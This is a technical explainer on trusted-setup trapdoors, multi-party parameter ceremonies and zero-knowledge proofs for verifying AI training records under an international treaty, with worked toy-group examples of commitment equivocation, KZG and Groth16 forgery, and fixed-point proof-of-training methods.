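For rival states, the hardest assumption to accept is that most of the committee is honest. If each of five members has a 20 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, corrupt members have a majority 5.8 percent of the time. With 21 members this falls to 0.1 percent, but replay takes about four times as much computation. Members from the same country are not independent, however, because their government can pressure them all at once. If two rivals appoint two members each, the neutral fifth member decides every disputed case, so both sides have to trust one person. A zero-knowledge proof requires no vote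 because each side can check it on its own computers, but the check is reliable only if nobody holds a secret that makes it possible to forge proofs.

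## What the secret behind the parameters allows

For a Pedersen commitment, the secret is the base-g logarithm of h, which is 7 in the toy group (p = 23, q = 11, g = 2, h = 13). Cryptographers usually write it as τ (tau) when it serves as a trapdoor. Compact proof systems also have trapdoors, and some of these let an outsider who knows them forge proofs of statements about a trainer's data.

### Opening one entry to two contents

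If h = g^τ, a Pedersen commitment is a power of g alone:

C = g^m h^r = g^(m + τr)

C therefore fixes only the sum m + τr, and any pair with m′ + τr′ = m + τr opens it equally well. A trainer that knows τ can choose any m′ and solve for the random number that goes with it:

r′ = r + (m − m′) / τ mod q

The January entry in the toy group was 16, a commitment to 5 with r = 3. Suppose the trainer wants to claim 2 units instead. Dividing by 7 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 8, so the trainer computes r′ = 3 + (5 − 2) × 8 = 27, which is 5 modulo 11. The verifier computes 2^2 × 13^5 = 4 × 4 = 16 and accepts.

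This is equivocation. It takes only one division and one addition, even with numbers of realistic size, and it leaves no evidence, because an honest trainer that had used 2 units could have drawn r = 5 by chance.

Range proofs don't stop a trainer who knows the trapdoor. The trainer could not give a three-bit range proof for March's 8 units, but the March commitment was also 16. With the trapdoor, the trainer can treat it as a commitment to 2 and give a valid proof that 2 is in range. The test for whether two regulators received the same total also fails. Suppose the trainer gives one regulator the commitment 16, which contains 5, and the other the commitment 2, which contains 9 with r = 2. The trainer then announces that the random numbers differ by 2. Both regulators confirm that 2 × 13^2 is 16 modulo 23 and conclude that they received the same total.

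### Generators that nobody chose

Nobody has to know τ if everyone computes g and h by hashing a public constant, as Wang and colleagues describe. SHA-256 produces a string of bits, which must then be converted into a group element. Modulo a prime p, one reads the hash as a number and raises it to the power (p − 1)/q, which always gives an element of the right subgroup. In the toy group this power is 2, so if the two hashes were 5 and 6, the generators would be 5^2 = 2 and 6^2 = 13, the ones used here. For elliptic curves, there are published procedures for converting a hash into a group element.

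The method fails if a programmer hashes the constant to a number t and sets h = g^t, because t is then the trapdoor and anyone can compute it.

The verifier has to recompute every generator from the constant and the published rule, and reject the generators in use if any of them differs from the recomputed value or equals 1. If the fifth generator in a tensor commitment is secretly the square of the third, for example, the trainer can add 2 to the tensor's third entry and subtract 1 from its fifth without changing the commitment. For the Hyrax commitment to a 405-billion-weight model, the verifier would have to recompute about 640,000 generators, but only once.

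A trainer that picks the constant itself gains very little. It could prepare a list of 2^60 powers of g with known exponents, then try 2^60 constants, hoping one produces an h on the list. On the curve BN254, its chance of success would be about 2^−134. Using a constant that nobody in the dispute chose, such as the output of a public beacon, would still avoid an argument about the choice.

A Pedersen commitment needs a trusted setup only if its generators were badly produced, meaning that someone either picked τ first and computed h from it, or supplied g and h without showing where they came from. The verifier cannot tell these two cases apart and should treat them alike. In *NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS*, Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro (2016) use the random number generator Dual EC, which had two public points of unexplained origin, as their leading example of subverted parameters.

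### KZG commitments

Some schemes need parameters with a pattern that hashing cannot produce. The best known is the KZG commitment, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. Its parameters are a powers-of-tau string:

g, g^τ, g^(τ²), …, g^(τ^k)

In the toy group with τ = 7, the first three elements are 2, 13 and 9. Hashing would give elements with unrelated exponents, and nobody knows a practical way to compute the third element from the first two without τ. So someone has to know τ while producing the string, or several people have to know parts of it.

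The trainer writes its data as a polynomial f. For the monthly totals 5, 4 and 8, f(X) = 5 + 2X + 8X² works, because modulo 11 it gives f(0) = 5, f(1) = 4 and f(2) = 8. The commitment is g^f(τ), which the trainer can compute from the string without knowing τ:

C = 2^5 × 13^2 × 9^8 = 16 mod 23

To show that the March total is 8, the trainer uses a fact from school algebra: f(2) = 8 exactly when X − 2 divides f(X) − 8 without a remainder. Here the quotient is 8X + 7. The trainer commits to the quotient in the same way and gets the proof 13^8 × 2^7 = 3. The verifier then has to check that

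f(τ) − 8 = (quotient at τ) × (τ − 2)

without knowing any of these numbers. It uses a pairing, a function on certain elliptic curves that makes it possible to check one multiplication between hidden exponents. The toy group has no useful pairing, but its exponents are small enough to compare directly. On the left, 4 − 8 is 7 modulo 11, and on the right, 8 × 5 is also 7.

The proof is a single group element, 48 bytes on BLS12-381, regardless of how much data the trainer has committed to, while a Merkle path into 405 billion weights takes 1,248 bytes. People accept the secret because of this saving and the very short proofs it makes possible elsewhere.

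Someone who knows τ does not need the quotient. For any position z and any false value y, they can compute

proof = (C / g^y)^(1 / (τ − z))

and the verifier's equation holds automatically. To claim that the March total was 1, the forger computes (16/2)^(1/5). Modulo 11, 1/5 is 9, and 8^9 is 9 modulo 23. The exponents confirm it: 4 − 1 = 3, and 5 × 5 = 25, which is also 3.

The forger used only the commitment C and the trapdoor τ. Someone with a KZG trapdoor can forge an opening of a stranger's commitment without having seen any of the data, whereas someone with a Pedersen trapdoor must know one opening to compute another.

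Anyone can use pairings to check that the elements of the string are successive powers of one number, τ, but this does not show that the string's creator has deleted τ. As Wang and colleagues note, the usual proof that a string is well formed also proves that its creator knew τ. Because people can copy digital data, there is no general way to prove deletion, although some theoretical schemes do so with quantum computers. Generating the string inside a secure chip requires trusting the chip instead, and researchers have broken the security of real chips.

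### What a Groth16 trapdoor forges

Groth16, a proof system that Jens Groth published in 2016, produces proofs of only three group elements. It turns the claim into a fixed set of equations, called a circuit. Its setup draws five secret numbers, α, β, γ, δ and x, and publishes group elements computed from them and the circuit. Each different circuit needs a new setup.

Write A, B and D for the exponents of the three elements in a proof. The verifier uses pairings to check that

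A × B = α × β + S + D × δ

where S depends only on the public statement and the parameters. (The secret γ cancels out.) A trainer without the secrets can combine the published elements into a proof that passes only if it has hidden data that satisfy the circuit. Someone with the secrets can pick A and B at random and solve for D:

D = (A × B − α × β − S) / δ

For example, let α = 3, β = 4, δ = 2 and S = 6, again modulo 11. With A = 5 and B = 2, the forger gets D = (10 − 12 − 6)/2 = −4, which is 7. The check gives 12 + 6 + 14 = 32, which is 10 modulo 11 and so equals AB. The calculation never uses the hidden data, so it works even when no such data exist.

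A forger often needs to know only δ. The elements for α and β are public, so the forger can use them as A and B. The first two products then cancel, leaving D = −S/δ. When the parameters come from the usual two-stage ceremony, anyone can compute the group element for S, so a forger who knows δ can finish the proof.

Anyone who holds the secret can forge a proof of any statement that the circuit can express. If the circuit checks that the log behind a Merkle root adds up to no more than a limit, the holder can produce a proof that passes for a log far over the limit, or for a root with no log behind it. Bingol warns in *Multi-party Setup Ceremony for Generating Tokamak zk-SNARK Parameters*, a specification for a blockchain project, that no verifier could distinguish such proofs from valid ones.

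The Merkle root remains binding because a hash function like SHA-256 has no known trapdoor. If the trainer has to open the root and hand over the log, the verifier will see the real total. A KZG trapdoor does more damage because it breaks the commitment itself, and with it the soundness of every proof system built on it.

### Who holds the trapdoor

The worst case for the ledger is a trainer that holds the trapdoor. It can deceive every verifier, so its openings and proofs are not evidence. Its own data stay confidential, as do the data of other trainers that use the same parameters. But once the verifier suspects that someone holds a trapdoor, it has no reason to believe the other trainers' honest entries either.

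**The verifier.** If a regulator generates the parameters and keeps the trapdoor to itself, the trainer still cannot cheat, so the regulator can rely on the commitments and proofs it receives. A Pedersen commitment still hides its content perfectly. Knowing that τ = 7 lets the regulator calculate which r goes with each possible m, but all eleven values of m remain equally likely. A Groth16 proof also reveals nothing if the parameters have the correct form, because the regulator could have produced an identically distributed proof using the trapdoor, without the hidden data.

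The regulator cannot use any of this to convince anyone else. Suppose the trainer opens the commitment 16 to Brussels as 5, with r = 3. Brussels can compute a second opening, 9 with r = 4, and tell Washington that the trainer admitted to 9. If the trainer disputes this by showing its own opening, Washington has two valid ones. From these it can compute the trapdoor τ = (5 − 9)/(4 − 3) = −4, which is 7 modulo 11, so it knows that somebody had τ, but not who.

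Requiring the trainer to sign its openings would stop Brussels from forging one in the trainer's name. It would not protect Washington if Brussels had secretly given τ to a European company, because the company would then sign false openings itself. Between rival states this is the more likely worry, so neither side's regulator can be the one to generate the parameters.

An outsider might hold the secret, such as a software supplier that kept it after running the setup or an intelligence service that copied it. What the outsider could do alone depends on the scheme. With a Pedersen trapdoor, an outsider who sees only the commitment 16 cannot open it, because they would need the logarithm of 16 to the base g. Once the trainer publishes an opening, the outsider can produce others. With a KZG or Groth16 trapdoor, the outsider can forge openings or proofs about anyone's data from the start.

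If the ledger accepts only signed entries, the outsider cannot post these forgeries as the trainer's. The outsider could still give the trapdoor to a trainer, which could then deceive everyone, and the ledger would contain no record of the transfer. The trainer's data remain hidden from the outsider under the same conditions as from a regulator.

Those conditions do not hold for every proof system. Bellare and colleagues point out that in some systems, someone with the trapdoor can extract the hidden data from an honest proof. The security argument for these systems relies on this extraction to show that the prover knows the data. Whoever creates the parameters can therefore keep the trapdoor and read the hidden data behind any proof that trainers later produce.

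### Parameters with the wrong form

A dishonest creator can also publish parameters that lack the required form. For Pedersen commitments in the toy group, the creator might supply h = 22, which is −1 modulo 23. The random number r then affects only the sign. A commitment to 5 with r = 3 becomes −9, or 14, and an observer who tries all eleven possible contents finds that only 5 fits. This destroys hiding, so the trainer also has to check the generators to protect itself.

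A powers-of-tau string made with τ = 0 is 2, 1, 1, and so on. It consists of successive powers, so it passes the pairing checks. But a commitment made with it depends only on the polynomial's first coefficient, so the trainer could change the coefficients for February and March without changing the commitment. Both sides should reject a string whose second element is 1.

Such attacks have worked on real software. In 2017 Campanelli and colleagues studied a protocol for selling the solution to a Sudoku puzzle, in which the buyer generated the proof system's parameters. By generating malformed parameters, the buyer could learn something about the solution from the seller's proof before paying.

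Bellare and colleagues asked which guarantees of a proof sent in a single message can survive when an adversary creates the reference string, the public parameters that both the prover and the verifier use. Besides soundness and zero knowledge, they studied witness indistinguishability, a weaker form of privacy in which nobody can tell which of two valid sets of hidden data the prover used.

| With an honest string | Must also hold with a malicious string | Result |
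|---|---|---|
| Soundness and zero knowledge | Soundness | Impossible, except for trivial claims |
| Soundness and zero knowledge | Zero knowledge | Possible under a strong new assumption |
| Soundness and witness indistinguishability | Both | Possible under a standard assumption |
| Soundness and zero knowledge | Witness indistinguishability | Possible if any system achieves the first column |

The impossibility proof in the first row uses the simulator that cryptographers describe to show that a system is zero-knowledge. The simulator is a program that creates a reference string together with a trapdoor, then uses the trapdoor to write convincing proofs without the hidden data. A cheating trainer can run the same program, publish its string and try to prove a false claim. If the forged proof is accepted, the system is not sound when the string's creator is malicious.

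Suppose instead that the simulator's proofs passed for true claims and failed for false ones. The verifier could then find out whether a claim was true by running the simulator on its own computer, without a trainer. A system can therefore have both properties only for claims that the verifier could efficiently settle alone.

Later papers tend to drop this exception. For example, Abdolmaleki, Lipmaa and colleagues (2020), in *On Subversion-Resistant SNARKs*, summarise the result as showing that soundness under a malicious string is incompatible with ordinary zero knowledge. The omission makes little difference for claims about training, since a verifier that could settle them alone would not need a proof. The result does not rule out keeping the data private under a malicious string, and the second row of the table shows that this is possible.

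In the construction behind the second row, the string contains g^s, g^t and g^(st). Every proof shows that either the claim is true or the prover knows s or t. Before proving anything, the trainer uses a pairing to check that the three elements fit together, and stops if they do not. Bellare and colleagues assume that nobody can produce such a triple without knowing s or t. Under this assumption, a malicious creator of the string must know one of them and could have written the proof without the hidden data, so the creator learns nothing new from the trainer's proof. Bellare and colleagues call the assumption "certainly strong", and it is hard to see how anyone could test it.

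The last two rows offer a trainer less than they seem to, because a trainer that has committed to a log can find only one log that matches the commitment. Witness indistinguishability hides which of two matching logs a proof used, so a proof could disclose the trainer's only matching log and still be witness indistinguishable.

The proof systems in practical use do better on privacy. Fuchsbauer (2017), in *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs*, proves that Groth16 remains zero-knowledge even with malicious parameters. The libsnark software library's version of Pinocchio, an older system, needs four additional group elements in its parameters for the same guarantee. As in the construction with s and t, the trainer must check the parameters before using them. A trainer that does so can protect its data whoever ran the setup, but a verifier has no comparable check against false proofs.

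### When the trainer publishes the string

An appendix to the paper by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues gives a general definition of training verification in which the prover publishes the reference string before the two sides exchange messages. The definition is there for comparison with learning theory, and the paper's security analysis does not depend on it. It is still a useful test because it does not specify what kind of string the prover publishes.

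With the hash-based proofs that the design mainly relies on, the trainer could publish the string without harm. The string would contain only public choices, such as which hash function to use, so the verifier could check it against its own copy of the standard, or ignore it and use that copy throughout. Bellare and colleagues likewise observe that subverting the string achieves nothing when the proof system ignores it.

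Hash-based proofs are meant to be both zero-knowledge and sound without any trusted string. They avoid the impossibility result because their security analysis treats the hash function as a random function and lets the simulator choose some of its outputs. A real trainer cannot choose the outputs of SHA-256, so running the simulator does not help it cheat. Both properties therefore depend on this idealised model of the hash function.

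With a structured string, such as the powers of tau or the parameters of Groth16, the same definition would let the trainer generate the secrets itself and prove anything, including false claims. In the paper's error bound, ε(proof) would then be 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing, however many steps the verifier sampled. If the verifier published the string instead, only that verifier could trust the proofs.

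The paper allows for an optional outer Groth16 proof around the hash-based ones. The outer proof would show that the verifier's program accepted the inner proof, and would take 192 bytes on BLS12-381 instead of about 200 kilobytes. A verifier that received only the outer proof would depend on the Groth16 setup for the whole audit. Someone with the trapdoor could forge the outer proof without producing an inner one, so the hash-based system would offer no protection, even though it has no trapdoor itself.

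## Generating parameters by multi-party ceremony

Generating the parameters for KZG commitments or Groth16 proofs requires a secret, τ, but no single person has to know it. Several participants can take turns choosing a factor of τ, using it to update the parameters and then deleting it. Recovering τ afterwards requires every factor. Wang and colleagues call the mathematical procedure a protocol and use "ceremony" only for an actual run of it, with its particular participants, software and published records.

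### Building the string in turns

Suppose Brussels and Washington want to generate the string g, g^τ, g^(τ²) in the toy group (p = 23, q = 11, g = 2). They start with τ = 1, so all three elements are 2. Brussels picks the secret 2 and raises the second element to the power 2 and the third to the power 2² = 4. Washington picks 9 and raises the second element to the power 9 and the third to the power 9² = 81, which is 4 modulo 11.

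| | g | g^τ | g^(τ²) | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| After Brussels (secret 2) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| After Washington (secret 9) | 2 | 13 | 9 | 18 = 7 |

The finished string is 2, 13, 9, the same as in the KZG example. Its trapdoor is 7, but Brussels knows only the factor 2 and Washington only the factor 9. Further participants would update the string in the same way.

Each participant checks the string it receives and publishes its update with a proof of three things:

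- It knows the secret that it used.
- The new string still consists of successive powers of one number.
- The secret was not zero, which would have erased all earlier contributions.

Without the first proof, Washington could ignore Brussels' contribution. It could pick τ = 5 and publish 2, 9, 8, a well-formed string whose trapdoor it knows. The first proof prevents this by requiring Washington to know the power that turns Brussels' 4 into 9. That power is 5/2, or 8 modulo 11, and in a group of realistic size Washington could not calculate it without Brussels' secret.

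Washington can prove that it knows its secret without revealing it. For the honest update from 4 to 13, it picks a random number to hide its secret 9, say 3, and publishes 4^3, which is 18 modulo 23. A hash of the published values then determines a challenge, say 5. Washington answers with 3 + 5 × 9 = 48, which is 4 modulo 11, and anyone can check that 4^4 and 18 × 13^5 are both 3 modulo 23.

Most ceremonies use a proof based on pairings for the same purpose. Because a ceremony publishes many of these proofs, they must also reveal nothing about the secrets and must not help a cheater fake another one. In *Snarky Ceremonies*, Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues found that the inventors of the proof had not proved enough about it, and they proved both properties for a slightly modified version.

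*Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation* (Bottinelli, 2020) points out that nothing can stop a participant from sending a wrong third element, but the pairing check on the string will expose it.

### Why one deletion is enough

If Brussels deletes its 2 and Washington keeps its 9, Washington knows that τ is 9 times an unknown number from 1 to 10, each of which gives a different τ. To identify the right one, Washington would have to find the power that turned 2 into Brussels' 4. In a real group this is about as hard as breaking a Pedersen commitment, although the attacker also sees the higher powers.

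The same argument applies when 99 of 100 participants are dishonest. It also applies if an official becomes dishonest after deleting the secret, because the official no longer has it to hand over.

A majority vote protects much less than a ceremony. The five-member audit committee discussed earlier, with a 20 percent chance of corruption per member, fails 5.8 percent of the time. A ceremony with the same five people fails only if all of them are corrupt, a 0.03 percent chance. Both figures assume that the members are independent, which isn't true if all five run the same faulty program.

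### Groth16 needs a second phase

In the universal phase of a ceremony, participants multiply factors into the powers of tau. The result works for every circuit up to a certain size and is the only setup KZG commitments need. Groth16 also needs a second phase, which is specific to each circuit.

Between the phases, someone combines the elements of the string as the circuit prescribes. In one of Bottinelli's simplified examples, the circuit corresponds to the polynomial 5x² + 3x + 1. From the string 2, 13, 9, anyone can compute

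9^5 × 13^3 × 2 = 8 mod 23,

which is g raised to the polynomial's value at τ. Nobody needs to know τ for this, so everyone can check the result.

The participants in the second phase then add the secret δ the same way others added τ, except that they divide by their secrets. With the secrets 4 and 6, the first participant computes 8^(1/4) = 8^3 = 6, and the second computes 6^(1/6) = 6^2 = 13. The complete secret is δ = 24, or 2 modulo 11.

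Each phase needs at least one honest participant, as Kohlweiss and colleagues prove, but it can be a different person in each phase. If everyone in the second phase colludes, they can learn δ and forge proofs, even if every participant in the universal phase was honest.

A powers-of-tau string is updatable, so a new participant can add another factor to τ years later, and the string is secure if any one participant was honest. Groth16's finished parameters don't allow this. They might include g^((τ² + τ)/δ), for example. To replace τ with 3τ, a newcomer would need g^((9τ² + 3τ)/δ), which nobody can compute without separate elements for τ²/δ and τ/δ, and publishing those would allow forgeries. A newcomer can still add a factor to δ, but adding one to τ requires redoing the second phase from scratch.

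### What a random beacon adds

The last participant can try many secrets and keep the one whose result it prefers. For example, Washington could make the second element start with twenty zero bits after about a million attempts. This would not reveal τ, but early security proofs could not rule out that the bias would help a forger.

The first protocols therefore made every participant commit to a secret before the start and guard it until the end. The organisers had to fix the list of participants in advance, and the ceremony stopped if anyone dropped out. Six people took part in the first ceremony for the cryptocurrency Zcash, in 2016. Its protocol could not handle more than a handful of people, according to Electric Coin Company's *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol*.

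*Scalable Multi-party Computation for zk-SNARK Parameters in the Random Beacon Model* (Bowe, Gabizon and Miers, 2017) replaced the commitments with a random beacon, a public source of random numbers that nobody can predict. After the last participant contributes, the coordinator applies a number from the beacon as one more factor. This change lets participants join, contribute and leave.

For a later Zcash ceremony, the organisers named a future Bitcoin block, then hashed its identifier 2^42 times in a row. This takes about 41 hours at 30 million hashes a second, while Bitcoin's miners find a new block about every ten minutes, so a miner who wanted to discard unfavourable blocks would not have known in time which ones to discard.

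Wang and colleagues go further and write that with a secure beacon, the protocol stays secure even if all participants are malicious. Their table lists the protocol by Bowe and colleagues as tolerating n corrupt participants out of n. This cannot be right for soundness. Suppose the beacon produces 3. The second element becomes 13^3 = 12, and the trapdoor becomes 7 × 3 = 21, or 10 modulo 11. If Brussels and Washington kept their secrets, 2 and 9, they can compute the trapdoor as 2 × 9 × 3 = 54, which is also 10 modulo 11. They know the 3 because it has to be public for anyone to check that the coordinator applied it.

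Other sources support the weaker guarantee. The Electric Coin Company states that one participant still has to be honest. Kohlweiss and colleagues write that the beacon "can just be treated as an additional malicious party". IOG, a blockchain company, writes that anyone who builds a string directly from public randomness reveals the exponents. Wang and colleagues themselves describe the guarantee elsewhere in the survey as "all-but-one-honest". If everyone colludes, the beacon stops them from choosing the trapdoor but not from knowing it, so it does not protect a verifier.

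Privacy survives even if all the participants collude, as *A multi-party protocol for constructing the public parameters of the Pinocchio zk-SNARK* (Bowe, Gabizon and Green, 2017) showed for an earlier protocol.

Rival states could probably do without a beacon. Kohlweiss and colleagues prove that the Groth16 ceremony is secure without one, because the bias the last participant can introduce does not help it forge proofs. Their proof assumes an attacker who can only combine group elements it has already seen, and treats the hash as a random function. Leaving out the beacon would avoid a dispute over who chooses it. Miners can influence block hashes, and Wang and colleagues warn that a coordinator in charge of the last step could deliberately introduce biased randomness.

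### What happened in more than 40 ceremonies

Wang and colleagues searched for every powers-of-tau ceremony held so far and found more than 40, nearly all for blockchain projects. The size of the string largely determined how many people took part:

| Ceremony | Data per participant | Time per participant | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGate, second phase | 370 GB | 14 hours | 5 |
| Hermez, second phase | 92 GB | 9 hours | 6 |
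| Perpetual Powers of Tau | 97 GB | 24 hours | 80 |
| Zcash Sapling, universal phase | 1.1 GB | 2.5 hours | 87 |
| Tornado Cash, second phase | 10.6 MB | 3 seconds | 1,114 |
| Ethereum | 7.2 MB | 3 minutes | 141,416 |

The Ethereum Foundation (2024) reports that Ethereum's ceremony ran for 208 days in 2023. Contributors signed in with a GitHub account or an Ethereum address. One person can own several of both, so there were probably fewer people than accounts. This overlap matters little for security, which requires only one honest contributor. The Ethereum Foundation (2023) also arranged special contributions with separate software and unusual sources of randomness, including one from a satellite.

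The survey proposes five properties for a good ceremony. It should run long enough for everyone to contribute, have no central coordinator, admit anyone interested, keep its records accessible and document its procedures. None of the ceremonies had all five. Most relied on a coordinator, who could have turned people away. The Ethereum Foundation reports that, for Ethereum's ceremony, the security company Sigma Prime checked the coordinator's software for accidental censorship.

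The lost records are more worrying. For 15 of the 39 entries in the survey's table, the public can no longer obtain all the transcripts, although many of the ceremonies were only a few years old. Some projects did not keep even the final result. Losing a transcript does not make the parameters less secure, but it prevents anyone new from checking them. A treaty ledger may be needed to settle disputes decades after the ceremony, so each party should store its own copy of the transcript. Even a transcript as large as DeGate's, with five contributions of 370 gigabytes each, would take up less than two terabytes.

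A blockchain program can replace the coordinator by checking each update and storing the latest string. *Lite-PoT* (Ng, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) cites a cost of $315 per contribution for an earlier design with a string of only 1,024 elements. The *Lite-PoT* program initially checks only that each contributor knows their secret. Anyone who later finds a malformed string can submit a short proof, and the program returns to the last valid version. This makes strings of 32,768 elements practical, provided somebody checks them.

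Even 32,768 elements are very few for AI training. A single KZG commitment to 405 billion weights would need a string about 12 million times as long. The largest string in the table, Perpetual Powers of Tau, supports circuits of up to 2^28 (about 268 million) constraints. The full-step proof that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe has about 2.6 × 10^13 constraints, about 97,000 times as many. If the work grew in proportion, each participant would have to download about 9 petabytes and compute for more than 260 years. A ceremony for training records is therefore realistic only for something small, such as the outer proof that a verifier's program accepted a larger proof.

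### Who should take part in a treaty ceremony

A verifier that contributed its own factor and then deleted it doesn't have to trust any other participant. For example, the United States can rely on the parameters even if it believes that China, the European Union and every laboratory kept their factors and pooled them.

If only trainers contributed, a verifier would get very little assurance, since every trainer could benefit from a forged proof. Trainers have less reason than verifiers to contribute, because they can protect their data by checking the finished parameters. But a laboratory that wants to check its competitors' claims is also a verifier, so it should take part.

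A country that doesn't take part in the ceremony has to trust that at least one participant was honest. This is plausible if two hostile governments take part, because either could stop a conspiracy by deleting its secret factor. But they might still agree to keep their factors and deceive everyone else, for example if both wanted to exceed a compute limit that they had pressed on other countries.

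### What a participant must still trust

A participant must trust its own machine. Bottinelli, who reviewed ceremony software for the security company NCC Group, describes how deletion can fail. When a function ends, its variables usually remain in memory. If the programmer adds a command to overwrite them, the compiler may remove that command because the program never uses the variables again.

Weak random numbers are just as dangerous. If a faulty generator can produce only 2^32 different secrets, an outsider can test all four billion against the participant's published update. If all the participants used the same generator, the outsider can find every factor and multiply them together, even though every participant was honest.

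States would therefore be wise to write their own software and run it on machines they bought themselves. Wang and colleagues recommend computers that never connect to a network. In the 2016 Zcash ceremony, participants carried data between machines on discs and destroyed the computers afterwards. Ethereum's ceremony had ten independent implementations, so an error in one would have affected only its users. These precautions don't help if the published protocol is wrong, as it was in Zcash's first ceremony.

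Brussels also needs to check the transcript. It saved the 4 it produced, so it can look for the 4 in the transcript and follow the updates from there to the final string. It must also confirm that the verification software uses this string. The Ethereum Foundation's *KZG Ceremony* page gives a SHA-256 hash of the full transcript for such comparisons. On a treaty ledger, every party could sign such a hash to prevent different parties from being given different parameters.

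### Refusals and late joiners

A state can't stop a ceremony in which participants contribute one after another by refusing to take part, because the coordinator waits until a deadline and moves on. But the state that refused has no assurance of its own that proofs can't be forged, and it could later dismiss an inconvenient proof as a forgery. A treaty could offer every party a slot and record the offer. It could also require parties to post their contributions directly to the ledger, so that a coordinator can't claim a contribution never arrived.

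A state might have good reasons to refuse to contribute to a ceremony. It may lack experts who can check the software, or may not want to endorse an agreement that it expects to leave. Proofs with a transparent setup avoid this problem because nobody has to contribute.

Suppose a sixth state joins two years after the ceremony. If the parameters are an updatable string, the new state can add its own secret factor and delete it. It can then trust every commitment and proof made with the new string, whatever the first five states did. It still can't trust those made with the old string, since anyone who knew the old trapdoor could have forged them. To get the same assurance about the old data, it would have to ask the trainers to commit to that data again and produce new proofs, which they can do only if they still have it.

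All parties also have to agree on when to switch to the new string. Ethereum settled on a single string. The Ethereum Foundation (2023) announced beforehand that its coordinator would stop accepting contributions once the network upgrade was ready to schedule.

With Groth16, the sixth state would have to add its factor to the universal string, and someone would then repeat the second phase for every circuit in use. The universal string would still include the first five states' factors, but repeating the second phase would discard their earlier contributions to it, so each would have to take part again to keep its own assurance.

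### A new ceremony for every new circuit

Groth16 also needs a new second phase whenever a circuit changes, even if nobody joins. Verification rules for AI training would change often, because trainers adopt new number formats and architectures, and programmers find errors in circuits. The universal phase does not have to be repeated. The Perpetual Powers of Tau ceremony began in 2019 and remained open, and several projects started their own second phase from its string as it stood after some contribution, such as the 11th or the 54th. But that string uses the curve BN254, and nobody has an efficient way to convert it for BLS12-381.

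An agreement with six circuits that each change four times a year would need 24 ceremonies a year, with 120 contributions if five states take part. If a state has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake in any one ceremony, it has a 21 percent chance of making at least one mistake in a year. The other four states may have deleted their secrets properly, but a state that joined to avoid relying on them would have no protection of its own for the affected circuit.

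PLONK, a proof system with a universal and updatable string, would reduce this to one ceremony and occasional updates. Its proofs are 560 bytes on BLS12-381, compared with 192 for Groth16, but the difference would hardly be noticeable on a ledger that holds gigabytes of Merkle roots.

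## Zero-knowledge proofs of training and the setup each needs

A treaty needs a setup ceremony only if its proof system depends on a secret. Most published systems for proving statements about neural networks use Pedersen commitments or hashes and need no ceremony, although an optional last stage that shortens the proof can introduce a secret. What these systems prove ranges from a single run of a finished model to every step of training.

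### From a computation to a random check

In the earlier example, a tiny model multiplies the input (1, 2) by the weights (3, 4) and gets 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. Suppose the trainer has committed to the weights and wants to prove this result to a verifier who knows the input. The proof uses arithmetic modulo q, as a Pedersen commitment does for its exponents, but a realistic q has 77 digits, so calculations with small numbers like these give the same results as ordinary arithmetic.

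The trainer draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. X(t) = 1 + t gives the inputs at t = 0 and t = 1, and W(t) = 3 + t gives the weights. The claim is now that X(0)W(0) + X(1)W(1) = 11. The trainer sends the product of the two lines,

g(t) = (1 + t)(3 + t) = 3 + 4t + t².

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 8 = 11. It then picks a random t, say 5, and checks that g(5) = X(5) × W(5), which here is 48 = 6 × 8. It can compute X(5) itself. W(5) is 5 times the second weight minus 4 times the first, so the verifier combines the two Pedersen commitments in the same proportions and the trainer opens the result as 8. As described, g and the 8 would reveal the weights, so zero-knowledge versions mask both with random numbers.

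Suppose the trainer claims the result is 13. It needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 13, such as 3 + 6t + t². At t = 5 this gives 58 instead of 48, so the check fails. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so a false claim passes with probability at most 2/q.

The sumcheck protocol checks a sum over 16,384 products in 14 rounds, each of which halves the list. To check a whole matrix multiplication, the verifier first combines the rows and columns using random factors, so that one sum stands for all the entries.

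The proofs for the individual layers also have to connect. In *zkLLMPoT*, the proof starts at the model's output and works backwards. Each layer's sumcheck reduces a claim about the layer's output to one claim about its input and one about its weights. The verifier checks that the claim about each layer's input is exactly the claim about the previous layer's output. At the end, the only claims left are about the public test data and the committed tables, and the trainer proves those about the tables by opening the commitments at random points.

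Activation functions, such as the one that sets negative numbers to zero, are not sums or products. Sun and colleagues commit to the binary digits of each number, including a sign digit, and express the function in terms of them. Most newer systems use a lookup argument, which shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

For example, let the table contain the pairs (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and suppose the model used (2, 2), (−1, 0) and (2, 2). The verifier picks a random factor, say 10, and replaces each pair by its input plus 10 times its output. The used pairs become 22, −1 and 22, and the table becomes −1, 0, 11 and 22. The verifier then picks another random number, say 3, and checks that

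1/25 + 1/2 + 1/25 = 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/25.

The left side has a term for every pair used, and the right side counts how often each table entry occurred. If the trainer had used the false pair (−1, 1), the pair would have become 9 and added 1/12 to the left side, and no table entry gives a matching term. The trainer proves both sums by sumcheck. The verifier has to compute the table itself, because otherwise the trainer could choose the activation function by choosing the table.

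Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into shares that add up to one, takes 56 to 64 percent of the proving time in *zkLLMPoT*'s tests on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights.

### Fixed-point proofs of floating-point training

Sumcheck needs exact whole numbers, so these systems convert weights to fixed-point numbers. zkDL (Sun and colleagues) multiplies every number by 2^16, or 65,536, and rounds, so 0.1 becomes 6,554. To compute 0.1 × 0.1, the trainer multiplies 6,554 by itself and gets 42,954,916. This result has been scaled by 2^16 twice, so the trainer divides it by 2^16 once and gets 655 with a remainder of 28,836. The trainer has to commit to the remainder and prove that it lies in the permitted range, because otherwise the trainer could choose the rounded result freely.

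GPUs use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits however small the number is. In zkDL's fixed-point format, the smallest positive number is about 0.000015, so an update of 0.000005 to a weight would round to zero. A GPU adding in 32-bit floating point would keep that update for any weight of ordinary size. Over thousands of steps, the two methods produce different weights.

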